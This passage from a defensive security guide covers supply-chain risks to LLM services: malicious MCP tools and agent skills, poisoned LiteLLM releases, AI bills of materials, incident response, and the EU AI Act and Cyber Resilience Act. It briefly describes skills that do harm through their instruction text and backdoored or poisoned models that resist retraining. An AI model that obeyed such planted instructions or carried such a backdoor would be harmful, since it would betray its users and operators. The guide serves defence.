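The better protection is to let agents and build machines install only from an internal list of approved packages. When a developer asks for a new package, someone looks at its age, publisher and source code, and checks that a known project's official documentation refers to it. This takes a few minutes, and most projects add packages rarely enough for it to be practical.

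### Malicious tools and agent extensions

Many tool servers run on the user's own machine, so adding one means running a stranger's program there. In April 2026, OX Security reported a flaw in Anthropic's software kit for the Model Context Protocol. The kit ran whatever command it was given to start a local tool server. Anyone with a valid user key for the LiteLLM gateway could exploit this to run commands on the gateway. LiteLLM's fix limits the feature to administrators.

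A tool can also become malicious after people trust it. *First Malicious MCP in the Wild* (Koi Security, 2025) describes postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Fifteen versions worked as expected. The next one added a hidden recipient to every message, so the package's developer received copies of everything the agents sent, including passwords and invoices. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week.

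Pinning the version would have kept existing users on a clean release. A list of permitted addresses would not have helped, because the copied messages went through the same email service as the genuine ones. A reviewer could have found the one-line change by comparing the new version with the previous one.

Extensions for personal agents have been a larger problem. In early 2026, Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's public registry and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. Most belonged to one campaign that presented malware as an extra program users had to install. This rate is far higher than those found on model hubs, but the registry was new and had few checks at the time.

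Like a chat template, a skill can do harm through its text alone, so a person has to read its instructions as well as its scripts. An organisation can limit the damage from anything that person misses by running each tool in its own container, with only the key it needs. An email tool then cannot access the provider keys in the gateway, although it can still misuse the email account.

Leaving out unnecessary components can also reduce supply chain risk. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, the Python package for using Mistral's models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral without using the package.

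### Waiting for updates or patching quickly

A waiting period gives other people time to find a malicious release. In March, PyPI received the first report 79 minutes after the upload, and both malicious releases were gone within about two and a half hours. A one-day delay would have been enough in both cases. PyPI gives three days as an example and notes that common installation tools can apply the delay automatically.

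Installing less often also helps. Suppose that an automated build fetched the newest LiteLLM once a day at a random time. Its chance of getting at least one of the malicious releases was

1 − (1 − 152/1,440) × (1 − 103/1,440) ≈ 17%

The numerators are the minutes each release spent on PyPI, and 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. A build that ran every hour would have downloaded both releases. A team that used a lock file and updated once a month at a random time would have had about a 0.6% chance of downloading one of them, even without a waiting period.

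A waiting period has value even if many people adopt it, because security companies scan new packages without waiting for customers to install them. Upwind's researchers, for example, were the first to report the October release. But if everyone waits, some malware may go undiscovered, since a user found the March malware after installing it. Waiting is also probably less effective against malware that stays inactive for weeks.

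The stronger objection is that old versions have known flaws. Version 1.83.0, the clean release that followed the March attack, had a flaw in its access key checks that allowed SQL injection, in which text from an outsider runs as a database command. *Security Update*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, lists 1.83.7 as the first fixed version. A team that stayed on 1.83.0 because it was known to be free of malware would have kept a gateway with a serious vulnerability.

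Attackers also rely less on public warnings than they once did. LiteLLM (2026) now assumes that they use AI to examine each new release, identify any flaw it fixes, and attack people who have not updated. If so, waiting three days to install a release can leave users exposed to a known flaw during that time.

On 6 October, LiteLLM completed a fix for a flaw that let an outsider become an administrator of the gateway. The flaw affected only installations with a paid licence. The company first gave the fixed version to these paying customers through a private registry. It published the details on 27 October, a week later than planned, because it had trouble reaching all of them and confirming that they had updated.

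Secrecy suited this case because the flaw affected only paying customers. If a flaw also affected free users, they would remain exposed while hundreds of companies held the fixed code, and an attacker could obtain any of those copies. LiteLLM is considering how to include free users but has already made the private registry permanent.

Urgency can also weaken the release process. LiteLLM relaxed its physical approval rule so it could release more often and add fixes to older versions. In the same weeks, the private release added to the workload because staff had to build and test each version twice. This extra work may have contributed to the decision, although LiteLLM does not say so.

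On 15 October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported advice to patch immediately. Users who patched that day got a clean version, but those who responded by turning on automatic updates could have installed the malware six days later.

Delaying updates too long can also cause failures. An engineer at FutureSearch was the first to flag the March malware, and afterwards the company routinely stayed a release or two behind. It later chose a version that lacked a three-week-old fix, and its billing program stopped finding cost data but reported no error. A three-day rule would have allowed that fix, so the incident is a reason to avoid indefinite delays but not a short wait.

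A sensible policy treats security fixes differently from other updates:

| Update | When to install it | Check before installation |
|---|---|---|
| New features or ordinary bug fixes | After three to seven days | Normal tests, and a search for reports of malware |
| A fix for a flaw that outsiders can reach | The same day | The exact version in the advisory, tested without real keys |
| A fix for a flaw in a feature the team does not use | After the normal wait | That the feature really is switched off |
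| A new package, tool or skill | After a person approves it | Publisher, age, source code and permissions |

Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. This is useful, but an attacker who controls a project might publish a false security warning to make people install a malicious version quickly. For a gateway, a person should therefore approve even an urgent update. The test can be short. For example, in an isolated container with no real keys, the October release would have tried to contact an unfamiliar address as soon as Python started.

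The conflict is much less severe if outsiders cannot reach the gateway. The flaw that LiteLLM fixed on 6 October required no password, but the attacker had to be able to connect to the server. If only the organisation's own applications can connect, most flaws of this kind can wait a day or two while someone tests the fix. Many public chatbots can be set up this way, since customers need to reach only the application and not the gateway behind it.

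## Keeping an inventory and responding to an incident

When a component turns out to be malicious, the team first has to find out which systems used it and which keys it could reach. After the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026, a company with good records could have answered both questions in minutes. A company without them would have had to search every server and laptop while the attacker was already trying stolen credentials.

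### What a bill of materials records

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, names two widely used formats for such a list of components, CycloneDX and SPDX. Both now cover AI models and datasets as well as ordinary software. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines CycloneDX 1.7, the current version, and SPDX (2024) includes models and datasets in the scope of version 3.0.1.

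The example below is a simplified CycloneDX file for a shop's chatbot. The shop trained an adapter on old support conversations and merged it into Qwen3-8B. The hashes are invented and are shorter than real SHA-256 hashes, which have 64 characters.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": { "component": {
    "bom-ref": "chatbot", "type": "application", "name": "shop-chatbot" } },
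  "components": [
    { "bom-ref": "model", "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "shop-support-8b", "version": "3",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7c1e..." } ],
      "pedigree": { "ancestors": [
        { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "Qwen/Qwen3-8B",
          "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "a40b..." } ] },
        { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "support-adapter",
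          "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "51d9..." } ] } ] },
      "modelCard": { "modelParameters": {
        "datasets": [ { "ref": "chats" } ] } } },
    { "bom-ref": "chats", "type": "data", "name": "support-chats-2025",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e2f7..." } ] },
    { "bom-ref": "engine", "type": "application",
      "name": "vllm", "version": "0.19.0",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "08ac..." } ] }
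  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "chatbot", "dependsOn": [ "model", "engine" ] } ]
}
```

The "ancestors" are the base model and the adapter that the shop combined. If the adapter turns out to be poisoned, a search for its hash leads to the merged model and then to the chatbot. The file also shows that the chatbot runs vLLM 0.19.0, which is older than the version that fixed the speculative decoding crash (0.24.0). The team can then check whether the chatbot uses speculative decoding. Some suppliers publish this kind of information in machine-readable advisories, which CISA recommends using to narrow down which systems are at risk.

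A model has several files, and each needs its own hash. CISA allows a bill of materials to leave out files that are not code. A chat template should still be included because it is a program, though it may not look like one.

The example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* lists a base model and a dataset but contains no hashes, and the dataset's version is "SNAPSHOT". A team that copied this example would have only names and version labels, which can later refer to different files.

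In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a much fuller list of what a bill of materials for AI should contain. It includes hashes of models and datasets, the models each model was derived from, the software needed to run the system, and the external services the system sends data to. The list has no entry for the keys that each component can reach, so a team has to record these separately. The team can list, by name, the keys each program can read, along with what they permit and who can revoke them. This record should never contain the keys themselves, and it should not go to customers with the rest of the bill of materials, because a thief would find it useful.

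Inventories can also easily leave out the software that builds the product and anything loaded after the service starts. The attackers in March 2026 reached LiteLLM through a security scanner in its build pipeline, and a list of the finished package's contents would not have included the scanner. If the serving engine can add an adapter while it is running, the team needs a log of these additions, because the bill of materials from the last installation will be out of date.

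### Fields that tools leave empty

Software can generate a bill of materials from a model's page on a hub, but the result is often incomplete. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. About 84% were text-generation models.

| Field | Files in which it was filled |
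|---|---|
| Name, type and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 59% |
| Training datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risks | 10% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

Almost every file had some text in the description field, but only 211 descriptions were more than a placeholder. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, which overstates how complete the files were because every file received 20 points for basics such as a format name and a serial number.

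The generator probably caused some of the gaps. The field for intended use was empty in all 97,940 files, although many developers describe this use on the model's page. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may have influenced the results. Their count also leaves out hashes, base models and adapters, so it does not show how often a generated file would help trace a poisoned adapter.

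The missing datasets are the most serious gap for an incident team. CISA writes that someone with a bill of materials should be able to conclude that a new vulnerability doesn't affect them if the vulnerable component isn't listed. A team can't draw that conclusion about a poisoned dataset when 61% of the files name no dataset. CISA also asks authors to mark missing information as unknown or withheld, which at least keeps readers from mistaking a blank for "none".

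Each time a company's installation script deploys a new version, it can record the adapter, the serving engine and the hashes it has just checked. A tool that generates an inventory from a model hub cannot identify which adapter or serving engine the company uses.

CISA expects an inventory to make responses much faster but gives no measurements. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and must be connected to tools that search for vulnerabilities.

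### Responding to a cost or capacity attack

The order below suits an attack that is still going on. If a thief is using a stolen key, the third step comes first.

1. **Identify the account or key.** Compare the application's records with the provider's usage records for the same period. If they agree, the requests are coming through the application, and its records should show which account is responsible. If the provider has recorded many more requests, someone is probably using the key directly. On the organisation's own GPUs, look for the accounts whose requests occupy the most memory.

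2. **Throttle the account.** Reduce its token and concurrency limits, and cancel the requests, batch jobs and agent sessions that are already running. Don't delete the account yet, because the customer may be innocent and deletion may destroy evidence.

3. **Revoke keys.** Revoke any key that the attacker may have, then look for new keys and service accounts that nobody in the organisation created. Give the replacement key only to the application that needs it.

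4. **Preserve logs.** Copy request records, billing data and account changes to a place the attacker cannot reach. Include key identifiers, token counts, network addresses and times with their time zone. Prompts may contain personal data, so restrict who can read the copies.

5. **Contact the provider.** Send the key's identifier, never the key itself, and the time of the first suspicious request. Ask whether the provider can see other credentials in use, and ask it to review the charges. If spending continues after the key has been revoked, call immediately.

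The team may block the wrong thing in the second step. If a web page or a tool is causing the long answers, the user whose account shows the high cost may have done nothing unusual. Blocking that user leaves the page or tool in place for the next person. If the same document or tool appears in expensive requests from several unrelated accounts, that is a strong sign that it is the cause.

When several applications share a key, revoking it stops them all, so staff may want to discuss it first. At the rate of Jet Night's supplier, a ten-minute discussion would cost about $20,000. The organisation should therefore decide in advance who may revoke a key without asking anyone.

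### Responding to a compromised component

1. **Isolate the affected machines.** Cut their network connections and pause automatic installations elsewhere. If investigators may need evidence, save a copy of the disk and memory before shutting anything down.

2. **Find every copy.** Search the inventory by hash, then by name and version. Also search container images, package caches, the internal model store and employees' computers. Include anything made from the component. A quantized or merged model has a different hash from the original, so the team needs the record of its ancestry to find it.

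3. **Remove the component.** Delete it from caches and internal stores as well, or the next build may install it again. Malware can leave other programs behind, as the October version of LiteLLM did, so it is safer to wipe a machine than to uninstall one package.

4. **Rotate keys.** Replace every key the component could read, without waiting for proof of theft. The old keys can be revoked at once, even while the search for copies continues. Install new ones only on clean machines, because any remaining malware would steal those too. Start with keys that can create other keys.

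5. **Rebuild from a known version.** Choose a version from before the compromise and check it against a hash recorded at the time. Look up its known flaws as well. Then examine anything the affected machines built or trained during the incident.

Afterwards, someone should try each old key to confirm that it no longer works. This check would have caught the key that the LiteLLM team forgot to revoke.

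### Why a poisoned model usually has to be replaced

A malicious library is separate from the rest of the program, so a team can delete it and install a clean one. A backdoor in a model is part of the same weights that produce the model's useful behavior, and there is usually no reliable way to tell which ones to change. If the team has the genuine original weights, it can use those instead of comparing the two sets to find the backdoor.

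*Sleeper Agents* showed that further training does not reliably repair a model either, and the team has no good way to check whether it worked.

The work needed to recover from poisoning depends on which component is poisoned. If it is an adapter that the service loads separately, the team can remove it and keep the base model. If the adapter has been merged into the base model, the team has to start again from the original base model. If the training data is poisoned, the team can return to the last version trained before that data arrived and repeat the later training without it. A poisoned chat template is easy to fix because the team can replace it without changing the weights.

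The team can do all this only if it has kept the base model, the adapter, the data and the training settings. The team should also look for datasets that the poisoned model helped to generate, since another model trained on them could learn the same behaviour.

Retraining may take days, so the team needs a substitute model that it has already tested with the service's instructions and tools. Otherwise the team will be under strong pressure to keep the poisoned model running, perhaps with a filter for the one known trigger.

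### Finding the mistakes before an incident

An exercise should require people to do the work rather than describe it. A team that only talks through revoking a key may never notice that the one person with permission to revoke it is on holiday.

| Exercise | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Add a document that causes very long reasoning to a test copy of the service | Staff block the user and leave the document |
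| Lower an account's limit while it has a long job running | The job carries on at full cost |
| Replace a live key at a quiet hour | A forgotten application stops working |
| Report a leaked test key at 3 a.m. | Nobody who is awake can revoke it |
| Ask for request logs from six weeks ago | The system has already deleted them |
| Declare an adapter malicious after planting ten copies of it, some renamed and some merged into models | A search by name misses several |
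| Rebuild a service without access to the internet | A necessary file was never stored |

The number of planted copies the team finds serves as a score. If it finds seven out of ten, it can look at what the other three have in common. It should also record how long it took to produce the lists of affected systems and keys. The test of old logs matters because an attack can last longer than the period for which logs are kept. In METR's case, logs kept for only two weeks would not have covered the beginning of the theft.

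### What the law requires in December 2026

| Rule or guidance | Who is covered | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, cybersecurity of high-risk systems | Providers of these systems | Law, but applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, security of the most capable general-purpose models | Providers of these models | Law, already enforceable for newer models |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | Law, applies since 11 September 2026 |
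| EU Cyber Resilience Act, full product requirements | The same manufacturers | Law, but applies from December 2027 |
| G7 and CISA lists for bills of materials | Anyone who chooses to use them | Voluntary |
| CycloneDX and SPDX | Anyone who chooses to use them | Voluntary technical standards |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes protection against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these requirements, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended text, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028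 to those connected with products that EU safety law regulates. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples from the list.

A company that sells software for screening job applicants should therefore use the extra year to prepare. A shop whose chatbot answers questions about parcels will usually not be covered.

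Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, to protect the model and the machines it runs on, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The amendment did not delay these duties. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 to models released from then on, and that the AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply. A business that only sends requests to a provider's model does not have to meet these duties.

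The Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to matter during an incident this month. It applies to hardware and software products, which can include a gateway or an assistant that customers install. It generally does not cover a chatbot available only through a website, unless a covered product depends on that chatbot to work. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, makes clear that the duty to report currently falls on manufacturers. The duty will extend to open-source software stewards, organisations that support open-source projects, in December 2027. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* states that "all entities" must now report, which is too broad.

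Manufacturers must report both vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Malware in an official release would almost certainly count as a severe incident. A customer whose key is stolen through a fake login page would normally have nothing to report under this law, although data protection law may apply if the thief could read personal data.

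According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or about a month after the fuller notification for a severe incident. Suppose a company that sells a gateway learns at 6 p.m. on a Friday that its latest release contains malware. Its early warning is due by 6 p.m. on Saturday and the fuller notification by 6 p.m. on Monday, so a team that works only on weekdays would miss the first deadline.

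According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the reporting duty continues even after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. A manufacturer does not have to report exploitation it knew about before 11 September 2026.

Reports go through an online platform run by ENISA, and some of its requirements could cause trouble at a weekend. The person reporting needs a personal EU login with two-factor authentication. Choosing the wrong national response team can invalidate the notification. Colleagues cannot see each other's unfinished drafts, so work may be lost when shifts change. Staff can use an exercise to check all of this except the final submission.

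From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to include a bill of materials in their technical documentation. The law requires it to list at least the top-level components, while CISA's guidance calls for all components, including those nested inside others. The fuller list is more useful in an incident because a compromised package is often several levels down.

In the United States, CISA's document states that it creates no new requirements. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) traces the federal government's interest in bills of materials to a 2021 executive order, after which agencies had to obtain security statements from their software suppliers. Federal policy has changed since then, so a supplier should follow its current contract. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped publish the G7 list, which is also voluntary in the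 UK and refers readers to the centre's guidelines for developing AI systems securely.

A customer can make voluntary guidance binding by putting it into a contract. A contract with a supplier of models or gateways could require a hash for every file, the names of all base models and training datasets, and notice of a compromise within 24 hours. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to warn the authorities that quickly, so a supplier covered by it would struggle to justify a longer deadline for its customers.
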